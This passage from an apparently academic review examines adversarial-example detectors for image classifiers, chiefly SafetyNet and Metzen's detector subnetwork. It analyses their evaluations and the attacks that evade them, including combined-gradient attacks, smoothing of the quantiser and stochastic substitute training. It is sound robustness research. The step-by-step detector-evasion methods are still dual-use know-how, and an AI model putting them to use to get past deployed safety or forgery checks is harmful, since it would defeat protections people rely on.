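By contrast, *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) derives a robustness guarantee that weakens as the power $n$ rises. The guarantee limits the share of bits an adversary may flip during each pass of recall before recall could fail. With few stored patterns, this share is just under $1/(2n)$, or about 17 per cent at $n = 3$ and under 2 per cent at $n = 30$. Gaikwad describes the bound as conservative, so a high-power memory may tolerate far more.

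Newer memories have done less well under direct attack. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) attacked modern Hopfield networks, which descend from the dense memories, with FGSM, PGD and several other gradient methods, and measured how accurately they reconstructed stored photographs. They usually did slightly worse than predictive coding networks, another brain-inspired design. The paper's own convolutional memory had much lower error than both, often by a factor of about ten. These tests measured reconstruction, not classification, so Krotov and Hopfield's original claim about digits still lacks a bounded white-box test.

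## How does SafetyNet recognise an adversarial image?

Krotov and Hopfield protected the classifier with a second network that processed the image directly. A detector can also use activations the classifier has already computed. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built a detector of this kind in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. SafetyNet followed later that year with a design meant to deny attackers a usable gradient.

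### The detector subnetwork

Metzen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, a 32-layer ResNet with 91.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and froze its weights. They then made an adversarial version of every training image. Their detector is a small subnetwork that branches off one of the classifier's inner layers, takes that layer's activations as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images. Against most attacks, it worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the classifier has extracted some abstract features but still has full spatial resolution.

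Half the test images were natural and half were adversarial, so guessing would score 50 per cent. SafetyNet's detector scored above 80 per cent against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30 per cent, although people could not see the changes to the images. On ten ImageNet classes it scored at least 85 per cent, except against one weak setting of one attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger setting of that attack scored 78 per cent on the weak one, so the activations did carry a trace of the attack that the first detector had not learned to detect.

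However, the subnetwork is differentiable, so an attacker who has it can follow its gradient and the classifier's at the same time. Metzen and colleagues wrote this attack themselves:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\big[(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}})\big]\Big).$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the true label, $L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. At $\beta = 0.3$, a pixel moves by the full step $\alpha$ if both gradients point the same way. If they disagree, it moves by 0.4$\alpha$ in the direction that fools the classifier. When each pixel could change by only one of its 256 levels, the attack brought the detector close to chance at $\beta = 0.3$ and $0.4$, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30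 per cent.

Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector against this attack, making new adversarial images throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70 per cent for every $\beta$. They suggested that either fewer images now fooled both networks or gradient descent had more difficulty finding them. The second would be gradient masking. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner confirmed that Metzen's design caught 99 per cent of simple attacks, then defeated it completely with a white-box attack.

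The subnetwork could also be much less accurate on attacks not used in its training. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM images scored 89 per cent on new FGSM images but 61 per cent on one version of DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step, moves to the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the label changes. Detectors trained on DeepFool did much better, scoring at least 81 per cent on every other attack, but on CIFAR-10 they did not transfer well. Metzen and colleagues claimed only that their detectors generalise to similar and weaker attacks.

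### From activations to a code

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, named both faults as their reasons for a new design. They wrote that the subnetwork's well-behaved gradients made it easy to attack, and that unseen attacks fooled it easily. The second charge is harsher than Metzen and colleagues' own figures, which depend heavily on the attack used in training. (The name is shared by unrelated systems, including a Google check on Android devices that *Vronicle* (2021) describes and an aircraft collision-avoidance design in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).)

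Lu and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial images produce different patterns of activation in a network's late ReLU layers than natural images do. The final layer has not learned to label such patterns reliably, so it misclassifies the image. If the hypothesis holds, a detector can look for these patterns without information about the attack that produced them. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) groups SafetyNet with other "network invariant" detectors, which share this assumption about activations.

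They distinguish two kinds of attack. A Type I attack aims only to fool the classifier. A Type II attack aims to fool the classifier and pass the detector as well. SafetyNet leaves the classifier as it is and adds these steps:

1. Choose a late layer. For ImageNet, Lu and colleagues used the layer called fc7 in VGG19, which has 4,096 units and comes just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10 they used a late layer of a 32-layer ResNet.
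2. Quantise each unit, replacing its activation with one of a few fixed levels. One threshold gives two levels and a binary code, and three thresholds give four levels and a quaternary code.
3. Compare the code with stored codes from natural and adversarial training images, using a support vector machine (SVM). This is a classifier that keeps some of its training examples and judges a new input by its similarity to them.
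4. Reject the image if the result is positive.

In one variant, Lu and colleagues attached a separate SVM to each of three layers and rejected an image if any SVM classified it as adversarial.

Quantising throws away most of the detail in the activations. Lu and colleagues thought this would help with unseen attacks, because the SVM could not learn from small features peculiar to the attack in its training set. They did not publish their code, and Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, noted that Lu and colleagues did not explain how to choose the thresholds. For their MNIST version, Hashemi and colleagues used the quartiles of the positive activations and replaced each activation with the middle of its range. If the first quartile were 0.4 and the median 1.0, for example, an activation of 0.9 would become 0.7. Their detector reached 95.15 per cent accuracy,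 so the design does not seem to depend on the original choice of thresholds.

### The decision function

For a code $c$, the SVM computes

$$f(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, y_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|c - c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b.$$

Each $c_i$ is a stored code, and $y_i$ is its label, taken here as $+1$ for adversarial and $-1$ for natural. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The exponential is a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how similar two codes are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate controlled by the width $\sigma$.

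If a binary code uses the levels 0 and 1, the squared distance between two codes is the number of units in which they differ. At $\sigma = 1$, the kernel value is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, for a stored code that differs in 2 units, and $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, for one that differs in 20.

| Units that differ | Kernel value at width 1 | Kernel value at width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.90 |
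| 200 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.37 |

An attacker wants to move the code towards stored natural ones. If the kernel width is 1 and the nearest natural code differs in 20 units, changing one of those units to match raises the kernel value from 0.000045 to 0.000075, which will hardly alter $f$ unless the other terms almost cancel. The slope of the kernel with respect to each differing unit is the same size as the kernel value. If 220 units differ, about 5 per cent of fc7, that value is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

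Quantisation removes even this small gradient before it reaches the pixels, because a quantised unit, like a rounded pixel, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient, and attackers usually get around it with BPDA.

A very narrow kernel would also make the detector less useful. If a new natural image differs from every stored code in 200 units, all its kernel values at width 1 are around 10⁻⁴⁴, so $f$ is practically equal to $b$. The same is true of a new adversarial image at that distance, so the SVM classifies both images the same way unless $b$ is almost exactly zero. Telling them apart requires a wider kernel. At width 10, a difference of 200 units gives a kernel value of 0.37 and a usable slope. A detector that works on new images is therefore likely to have some gradient in its kernel, which leaves quantisation as the main obstacle.

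The SVM learns a boundary between two sets of examples. It rejects a code unlike any in either set only if $b$ is positive, so it does not test whether a code is unusual.

### Rejecting uncertain answers

Lu and colleagues found that the SVM missed some adversarial images, mostly those the classifier mislabelled with low confidence. DeepFool produces many of these because it stops just past the class boundary. When an attack went further and made the classifier more confident in the wrong label, the activations became more abnormal and the SVM caught the image more easily.

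They therefore added a second rule, which divides the runner-up class's probability by the top class's:

$$\text{reject if } \frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)}} > \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.25 \text{ for CIFAR-10},\quad \tau = 0.5 \text{ for ImageNet}.$$

If the classifier gives "dog" 60 per cent and "cat" 15 per cent, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.25 and the image just passes on CIFAR-10. At 50 and 20 per cent the ratio is 0.4, so the image fails on CIFAR-10 but would pass on ImageNet. An adversarial image on the boundary between two classes has a ratio close to 1 and fails on both. An attacker has to push the image far enough past the boundary to satisfy this rule without producing activations that the SVM classifies as abnormal.

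The rule rejects 7.22 per cent of natural images on CIFAR-10 and 10.98 per cent on ImageNet, slightly more than the maximums of 7 and 10 per cent that Lu and colleagues state. It rejects more on ImageNet, despite the looser threshold, because the classifier is less confident there, averaging 81.55 per cent confidence on natural images against 95.45 per cent on CIFAR-10. The classifier would probably have mislabelled some of the rejected images, so not every rejection is a loss. However, the SVM's own false rejections can only add to the total.

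This rule is easy to overlook because the version of the paper Lu and colleagues published at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, gives it only in the supplementary material. Hashemi and colleagues included it in their version, with the threshold of 0.25.

### Bars and p-domains

Lu and colleagues offered a theory of why adversarial images should produce unusual activations. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it divides the space of possible images into cells and is linear within each one. Crossing from one cell to another switches at least one ReLU on or off. There are vastly more cells than training images, so most cells contain no training image, and training does little to constrain what the network does there.

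They call a group of such cells a "p-domain" if it meets three conditions. It contains few or no training examples, natural images are very unlikely to fall in it, and some unit has a large output inside it and a small output outside. To show that a ReLU network can represent a p-domain, they built one from a "bar function", which responds only when a single input $x_i$ is within $\epsilon$ of a chosen value $s$:

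$$\phi(x; i, s, \epsilon) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(R(x_i - s + \epsilon) - 2R(x_i - s) + R(x_i - s - \epsilon)\Big), \qquad R(u) = \max(u, 0).$$

The $\epsilon$ here is the half-width of the bar and has nothing to do with the attacker's bound. With $s = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the function is 1 at $x_i = 0.5$. At 0.55 it is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.1 = 0.5, and at 0.7 it is (0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1)/0.1 = 0. A second ReLU combines several bars:

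$$b(x; \mathcal{I}, s, \epsilon) = R\Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \phi(x; i, s_i, \epsilon_i) - |\mathcal{I}| + 1\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of inputs involved and $|\mathcal{I}|$ is their number. With two inputs, the result is 1 if both bars are at their peak, but zero if either bar is zero. The combined function is a small bump around one point. If it involves ten pixels, each with a bar that covers a fifth of the pixel's range, the bump lies inside a box that takes up about one ten-millionth of the space, and natural images would almost never land in it.

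A network could therefore do well on natural test images and still have many p-domains. An attacker who finds one close to a natural image can use the large output inside it to change the class scores. To reach the p-domain, the image must cross many cell boundaries, switching many ReLUs, which would produce the unusual pattern that SafetyNet is designed to detect. Lu and colleagues think p-domains arise because training overshoots and leaves large outputs in empty cells. The usual penalty on large weights is too weak to remove these outputs.

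The construction proves that a ReLU network can contain p-domains, but trained networks may have few or none. Lu and colleagues present the theory only as one possible explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, which fits the theory. But two natural images also lie in different regions, so the finding doesn't show that the adversarial image's region is unusual.

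### Is a matching code hard to find?

An attacker could avoid using the SVM's gradient by taking the code of an image that SafetyNet accepts and looking for an adversarial image with the same code. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that this search is intractable. They assume that at least one unit encodes a weighted sum of bump functions. The argument relies on the fact that the set of images giving that unit a prescribed binary value can be disconnected, and therefore not convex. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

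That conclusion doesn't follow. The paper's example has one input and two bumps, centred on 0 and 1. With a half-width of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the unit's code is 1 if the input is within 0.2 of either centre. These inputs form two separate intervals, but the attacker needs only one point in either. At a starting input of 0.7, the unit's output before quantisation is 0.25 and rises as the input moves towards 1, so following the slope soon leads to a solution at 0.8. An attacker starting at 0.5, between the bumps, would find no slope but could try another starting point.

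Non-convexity rules out some guarantees that a search will succeed, but non-convex searches often succeed anyway, including those used to train neural networks and to find ordinary adversarial examples. A proof of hardness would have to show that every practical method fails on networks like the ones Lu and colleagues used. The attacker also needs only a code for which $f$ is negative and an image whose probability ratio is under the threshold, not an exact match.

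Earlier work had already done something close to the search that the SafetyNet paper called intractable. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an almost invisible change to one image can make its internal representation mimic that of a different natural image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) gives a simple way to do this. It computes the squared distance between an image's activations at a layer and a target set of activations, $\|t - f^{(l)}(x)\|^2$, and repeatedly changes the pixels along the gradient that reduces it. The gradient is available because the attacker uses the activations before they are quantised.

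Suppose an attacker makes a picture of a cat match a picture of a bus at fc7. The rest of VGG19 computes its answer from fc7 alone, so a perfect match would give the cat the same label, confidence and code as the bus, and SafetyNet would accept the cat if it accepts the bus. Quantisation makes the code easier to match, because each unit's activation only has to be on the same side of each threshold as the bus's. If the bus's activation is 2.7 and the threshold is 1, an activation of 1.8 gives the same code.

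In practice the matches are approximate, and neither work included an attack on SafetyNet. With a narrow kernel, a few dozen units on the wrong side of a threshold could break the match. But the results count against the strong form of the hypothesis, because they show that an adversarial image can have activations close to those of natural images. They also show that gradient search can control thousands of activations at once. Hashemi and colleagues later evaded their rebuilt SafetyNet in 98 of 100 cases with a heuristic search through substitute models.

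Lu and colleagues seem to have recognised part of the difficulty. They point out that hiding gradients does not protect existing networks, because an attacker can use the gradients of a similar network, but they describe their own "gradient obfuscation" as quite robust. They say the ideal would be a discrete problem that "does not naturally admit smoothing". SafetyNet's problem can be smoothed, and their own Type II attack does this by replacing the quantiser with a sigmoid and widening the kernel.

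### What SafetyNet shares with saturated networks

Lu and colleagues justify SafetyNet's design by the difficulty of the attacker's search and never appeal to biology, whereas Nayebi and Ganguli began with the behaviour of dendrites. Lu and colleagues come closest when they cite Krotov and Hopfield's associative memory as a network that appears robust but needs more testing. The two systems work in a similar way, since a narrow kernel in SafetyNet, like a high power in the associative memory, lets the best-matching stored patterns dominate the decision. Lu and colleagues say that SafetyNet "works like a matcher", but they don't present it as a model of human memory.

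SafetyNet and the saturated networks both lack a usable gradient, and a saturated sigmoid unit is much like one unit of a binary code. But Brendel and Bethge showed in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) that the saturated networks' zero gradients came from rounding, and that reducing the units' gain recovered a usable slope. SafetyNet's quantiser has a true slope of zero, so the attacker has to replace the quantiser with a different function. The quantiser is also only in the detector, so the classifier's gradient remains intact and a Type I attack can use it as if SafetyNet were not there.

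## Did SafetyNet withstand attack?

Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, first with Type I attacks, which aim only to fool the classifier, and then with Type II attacks, which also try to evade the detector.

### Attacks on the classifier alone

For the Type I tests, Lu and colleagues made adversarial images with FGSM, two iterative versions of it (one bounded in L-infinity and one in L2) and DeepFool. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, it was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork, which works on unquantised activations. Quantising therefore reduced accuracy very little. They published these results only as graphs.

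A deployed detector will also face attacks that were not in its training set. To test this, the SafetyNet paper trained a detector on the L-infinity attack and tried it on the others. On CIFAR-10, SafetyNet generalised better to the unfamiliar attacks than the subnetwork did, and on ImageNet it lost relatively little accuracy. This fits the paper's argument that quantising keeps the SVM from learning patterns specific to one attack. However, the attacks were similar, since all of them follow the classifier's gradient. The Type I tests did not include Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was already public.

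DeepFool was hard to detect on ImageNet. The dataset has 1,000 classes, and an image's class is often close to a similar one, such as another breed of dog, so DeepFool can change the label before the activations become unusual. DeepFool became much weaker when it had to produce a label outside the classifier's original top five.

### Attacking a system that has no gradient

For their Type II attack, Lu and colleagues replaced the quantiser with a sigmoid and widened the kernel. For a binary code with threshold $t$, a sigmoid of this kind has the form

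$$\tilde q(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (h - t)}},$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation and $\lambda$ sets how steep the curve is. With a larger kernel width $\sigma$, stored codes further from the image's own code also contribute a slope. The attacker can then follow the gradient of the smoothed system and submit the result to the real one.

The choice of $\lambda$ involves a trade-off. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a unit's activation is 0.5, so its true code is 0.

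| $\lambda$ | Smoothed code | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Lowering $\lambda$ from 100 to 1 turns a useless slope into a good one, but the smoothed code goes from almost exact to badly wrong. If all 4,096 units in VGG19's fc7 layer were wrong by 0.38, the squared distance between the smoothed and true codes would be about 580, the same as if 580 units had flipped. An image that passes the smoothed detector could therefore easily fail the real one.

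Lu and colleagues acknowledged that smoothing "can significantly misapproximate SafetyNet", but they still took the failure of their attack as a sign that the system is hard to defeat. An attack on a poor approximation can fail even when the original is easy to fool. BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues published the following year, avoids much of this problem because it uses the real system on the forward pass. An attacker could also start with a small $\lambda$ and a wide kernel, then increase $\lambda$ and narrow the kernel during the search, so that the early steps have a gradient to follow and the later ones are accurate. Lu and colleagues describe neither approach, and they don't give the values of $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ they used.

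### Results of the Type II attacks

Lu and colleagues attacked both SafetyNet and the subnetwork by targeting the classifier and the detector together. In "DeepFool, top 5", the attack has to push the image out of the original top five labels. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector missed, so lower is better. The confidence rule, SafetyNet's second test, rejects an image if the runner-up class is too close to the top one. Lu and colleagues gave the subnetwork the same rule for comparison.

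| Data and attack | SafetyNet's SVM alone | SVM with confidence rule | Subnetwork alone | Subnetwork with confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 19.73 | 9.86 | 20.73 | 19.69 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 18.70 | 7.32 | 12.30 | 11.57 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 6.86 | 3.41 | 1.89 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.01 | 8.32 | 96.24 | 35.39 |
| ImageNet, L0 | 25.15 | 23.19 | 70.52 | 52.56 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 26.40 | 15.05 | 36.43 | 26.66 |
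| ImageNet, FGSM | 12.97 | 8.26 | 21.25 | 12.16 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.26 | 2.32 | 100.00 | 4.49 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool, top 5 | 30.08 | 15.52 | 42.24 | 21.99 |

With the confidence rule, SafetyNet let through between 3.41 and 9.86 per cent of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 and between 2.32 and 23.19 per cent on ImageNet. It did better than the subnetwork in every ImageNet test. On CIFAR-10, the subnetwork did better against FGSM with or without the rule, and against the L2 attack without the rule.

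These percentages count every image the attacker tried, including those that never fooled the classifier. The detailed results make it possible to separate the two stages:

| Data and attack | Images that fooled the classifier | Share of these the SVM missed | Share missed with confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 39.5% | 50% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.6% | 63% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 24.8% | 28% | 14% |
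| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 96.2% | 23% | 9% |
| ImageNet, L0 | 100% | 25% | 23% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 95.3% | 28% | 16% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 37.8% | 34% | 22% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 100% | 45% | 2% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool, top 5 | 100% | 30% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack fooled the classifier less than a third of the time, although the classifier was an ordinary ResNet with no protection. When the attack did fool it, the SVM missed 63 per cent of the images. The 18.70 per cent in the first table is therefore low more because the attack often failed to fool the classifier than because the detector caught it. Fooling both at once may be harder than fooling one, but a badly balanced loss or a misleading gradient from the smoothed detector would also make the attack fail more often. The ImageNet results are more favourable to SafetyNet, because most attacks fooled the classifier nearly every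 time and the SVM still caught more than half of the images.

The figures with the confidence rule need more caution, because the attacks do not seem to have aimed at the rule. They fooled the classifier equally often with and without it, which suggests that Lu and colleagues applied it to finished images. An attacker who knows the rule can aim for a more confident answer. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

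$$\frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)}} = e^{-(Z_{(1)} - Z_{(2)})} \le 0.25 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad Z_{(1)} - Z_{(2)} \ge \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

To pass the rule, the wrong class has to lead by 1.39 on CIFAR-10, and by 0.69 on ImageNet, where the threshold is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's attack already let the attacker set this lead, through the margin $\kappa$. The rule was bound to catch most DeepFool images because they barely cross the class boundary. On ImageNet it cut DeepFool's success from 45.26 to 2.32 per cent against SafetyNet, and from 100 to 4.49 per cent against the subnetwork. A more confident attack would pass the rule more often but might be easier for the SVM to catch, and Lu and colleagues' tables don't show which effect would be larger.

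SafetyNet's largest advantage over the subnetwork also came against DeepFool, but the attack probably produced almost the same images for both detectors. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's average confidence was 73.71 per cent on the images made against SafetyNet and 73.72 per cent on those made against the subnetwork, and the confidence rule rejected 63.22 per cent of each set. On ImageNet, both figures were identical for the two detectors. Attacks fitted to two very different detectors would be unlikely to agree so closely. If the images were almost the same, the DeepFool results provide little evidence about how SafetyNet would perform against an attack designed for it.

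### SceneProof

Lu and colleagues also built SceneProof, an application in which fooling the classifier would have practical consequences. It is meant to let people prove that a photograph shows a real scene without calling in experts. The photographer uses a camera with a depth sensor, which records how far away each point is, and a VGG19 classifier protected by SafetyNet checks whether the photograph and depth map match. Photographs are easy to edit, but it is much harder to edit a depth map convincingly to match the altered photograph.

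The classifier's training set contained 283,560 pairs of photograph and depth map. Half were real living rooms and bedrooms that other researchers had captured with a Kinect sensor. The rest were fakes, for example pairs whose depth map belonged to a different photograph or was estimated by a network from the photograph alone. On ordinary test pairs, the classifier correctly identified 97.7 per cent of the real scenes and 91.8 per cent of the fakes. Type I attacks cut these figures to 15.3 and 33.1 per cent. SafetyNet's detector on fc7 flagged 81.0 per cent of the attacked real scenes and 88.6 per cent of the attacked fakes, but it also flagged 11.6 per cent of the unaltered real scenes.

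Lu and colleagues then tested kinds of fakes absent from the training data, using detectors on two layers and rejecting a pair if either detector flagged it. The system accepted as real 4.2 per cent of the fakes in which every depth value was zero, about 12 per cent of those with heavily compressed images, and about 40 per cent of 30 pairs from a stereo-vision dataset. The average over five kinds of fake was 17.3 per cent. Because nobody had searched for changes that would fool the system, this test measures how it handles unusual data, although Lu and colleagues present it as a test against unfamiliar attackers.

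The main security test used 3,200 randomly chosen test pairs, and the attacker could alter only the depth map. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of fakes accepted as real, and the second is the percentage of real scenes labelled fake without being flagged by the detector. The transfer attacks used images made using a different network, which Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned to label adversarial examples as fake.

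| Attack | VGG19 alone | With subnetwork | SafetyNet on fc7 | SafetyNet on three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 0.6 | 8.4 / 0 | 9.7 / 0 | 8.4 / 0 |
| White-box, Type I | 32.8 / 55.3 | 13.4 / 9.5 | 9.9 / 5.0 | 8.4 / 0.3 |
| White-box, Type II | 32.8 / 55.3 | 26.3 / 21.9 | 16.3 / 3.7 | 13.2 / 2.6 |
| Transfer from VGG19, Type II | 20.0 / 3.1 | 17.1 / 0 | 17.2 / 0 | 17.2 / 0 |
| Transfer from ResNet, Type II | 15.6 / 40.3 | 8.5 / 31.3 | 1.3 / 27.2 | 0.3 / 25.0 |

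Against the white-box Type II attack, SafetyNet on fc7 accepted 16.3 per cent of fakes as real, compared with 26.3 per cent for the subnetwork. Adding detectors on two more layers reduced SafetyNet's rate to 13.2 per cent. However, the attack was not strong. It made the unprotected VGG19 accept only 32.8 per cent of fakes, up from 16.3 per cent with no attack, and gradient attacks on unprotected networks usually succeed far more often. Restricting the attacker to the depth map may partly explain the low success rate.

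The transfer attacks are a clearer sign that the white-box figures understate what an attacker could do. On VGG19 alone, the white-box attack was the strongest in both directions, as expected. Against SafetyNet on fc7, adversarial images made on the ResNet caused 27.2 per cent of real scenes to be labelled fake without being flagged, compared with 3.7 per cent for the white-box attack. For fake scenes labelled real, images made on another VGG19 also did slightly better than the white-box attack, at 17.2 against 16.3 per cent. Athalye and colleagues later listed this reversal among the signs of masked gradients. The subnetwork, whose gradient is usable, showed the same reversal for real scenes, so a poorly tuned attack probably explains some of it.

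The scoring also makes SafetyNet look more useful to honest photographers than it is. The Type I attack made VGG19 label 55.3 per cent of real scenes fake, and SafetyNet flagged all but 5.0 per cent. But when SafetyNet rejects a real picture, the photographer still has no proof that it is real, so an attacker who wanted to discredit it has succeeded. SafetyNet helps more with the problem that most concerned Lu and colleagues, fakes passing as real.

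### Stochastic substitute training

In 2018, Hashemi and colleagues published what seems to be the only attack designed by outsiders to defeat SafetyNet. Their method, stochastic substitute training, trains differentiable copies of a defended system on noisy versions of the images the attacker wants to alter. The attacker needs to see the classifier's logits and the detector's score, but not the weights, the training data or the layer to which the detector is attached.

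Their rebuilt SafetyNet for MNIST used a small convolutional network with 99.15 per cent accuracy as its classifier. The detector used a layer of 2,048 units, and they trained it on adversarial examples made from 5,000 training images with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The attack had these steps:

1. Make seven copies of the 10,000 MNIST test images and add random noise to each. The noise in the first copy changes each pixel by up to 0.05, in the second by up to 0.1, and so on up to 0.35.
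2. Send all 70,000 images to SafetyNet and record the logits and detector scores.
3. Train two substitute classifiers to reproduce the logits, and a substitute detector to reproduce the scores directly from the pixels.
4. Follow the substitutes' gradients to make an adversarial image, using Carlini and Wagner's loss and small steps.
5. After each step, submit the image to the real SafetyNet. It counts as a success if the classifier gets it wrong, the probability ratio is below 0.25 and the detector accepts it.
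6. After a success, put more weight on keeping the change small. Until then, allow larger changes. Run 300 steps, then restart with a higher confidence margin, for three runs in all.

In step 3, the substitute classifiers minimise the average squared difference between their own logits and the target's,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(Z_j^{\text{target}}(x_i + r_i) - Z_j^{\text{sub}}(x_i + r_i)\Big)^2,$$

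where $K$ is the number of classes and $r_i$ is the noise added to image $x_i$. The noise rarely needs to change the label to be useful. If the logit for "3" falls slightly when some pixels become brighter, the substitute can learn that brightening those pixels is a good direction for an attack. Logits show such small effects more clearly than probabilities do.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how much noise helps the attacker on another MNIST model. When the substitute was trained on noisy images, the average adversarial change had an L2 length of 1.57, compared with 3.10 without the noise. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.25, so the substitute trained with noise was almost as useful to the attacker as the model's own gradient.

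SafetyNet's missing gradient gave so little protection because an attacker could get gradients from a substitute detector. The quantiser and the kernel determine how SafetyNet's score depends on the activations, but the attacker needs only a smooth function from pixels to scores that is roughly right near the images being attacked. Lu and colleagues had smoothed each component separately and hoped that the result would still behave like SafetyNet. Hashemi and colleagues instead fitted a smooth function to SafetyNet's actual outputs and checked every step against the real system.

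The attack succeeded on 98 of the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and the detector accepted, with an average L2 change of 3.37. That is about as much as turning 11 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, or changing every pixel by 0.12.

Before this attack, SafetyNet could have seemed a strong defence on the same data. Hashemi and colleagues also tried two black-box attacks, counting an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The first attack trained a substitute model on the classifier's labels, starting from 150 images, and then ran FGSM on the substitute. It never succeeded, even when each pixel could change by 0.5. The second made images that fooled four separately trained MNIST networks and submitted them to SafetyNet. Its best success rate was 17 per cent, and the successful changes had an average length of at least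 5.58.

Neither black-box attack accounted for the detector when making its images, and both had less information than stochastic substitute training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better substitutes. Repeatedly checking images against the real detector may have contributed as much. Still, SafetyNet's resistance to the black-box attacks gave evaluators no evidence of how it would perform against an attack that accounted for the detector.

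### How far the result carries over

The attack shows that this version of SafetyNet fails against an attacker who can see its scores. A white-box attacker can see them too, so the result is also evidence against Lu and colleagues' claim that SafetyNet is hard to fool even with full access. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who sees only the final label, because both black-box attacks did badly.

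Hashemi and colleagues tested a reconstruction of SafetyNet on data that Lu and colleagues had not used. They write that the attack works for any choice of quantisation thresholds, but report results for only one. They also don't give the width of the SVM's kernel. A narrower kernel might have made the detector's scores harder to copy, although a very narrow one would have made the detector less accurate on new images.

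MNIST is also a much simpler dataset than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In a 2017 talk on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini listed "MNIST is insufficient" among his lessons for testing defences. When a defence claimed security on both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one. Their concern was that a defence may work on MNIST but fail on richer images. SafetyNet failed on MNIST, which makes it less likely that the design would resist attack on harder data. But the attack might be less effective there, because a substitute has to approximate a more complicated function. Hashemi and colleagues did use the method on CIFAR-10 against an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding. With four substitutes, it succeeded on all 100 images, with an average L2 change of 2.79. That network had no detector, so the result is only partial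 evidence that the attack would defeat SafetyNet on CIFAR-10.

The 98 per cent figure is hard to compare with others because there was no fixed bound on the size of the changes. The average of 3.37 could include a few very large changes. It is about twice the 1.57 that the same method needed against the other MNIST model. SafetyNet may therefore have made the attack harder, although the two classifiers may also have differed in other ways. A test at several fixed bounds would show how much protection remained when the changes had to be small.

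### Later assessments

In a 2017 talk, Carlini named SafetyNet among recent defences whose robustness was still an open question. It was not one of the ten detectors he and Wagner defeated. Later surveys relied mainly on the original results. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* gives SafetyNet four stars out of five for its detection rate on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, based on figures from SafetyNet's designers. The review marks several other detectors "Circumventable" but not SafetyNet, although Hashemi and colleagues had already evaded a version they rebuilt. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) calls SafetyNet relatively robust to Type II attacks, but says it may work less well on adversarial examples close to the natural images of the target class.

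In *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, Joosse (2021) tested basic forms of SafetyNet and of Metzen and colleagues' detector with a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exists. The conditions were that an image is within 0.002 per pixel of a natural one, the classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it. A solver does not follow gradients, so masking them offers no protection against it.

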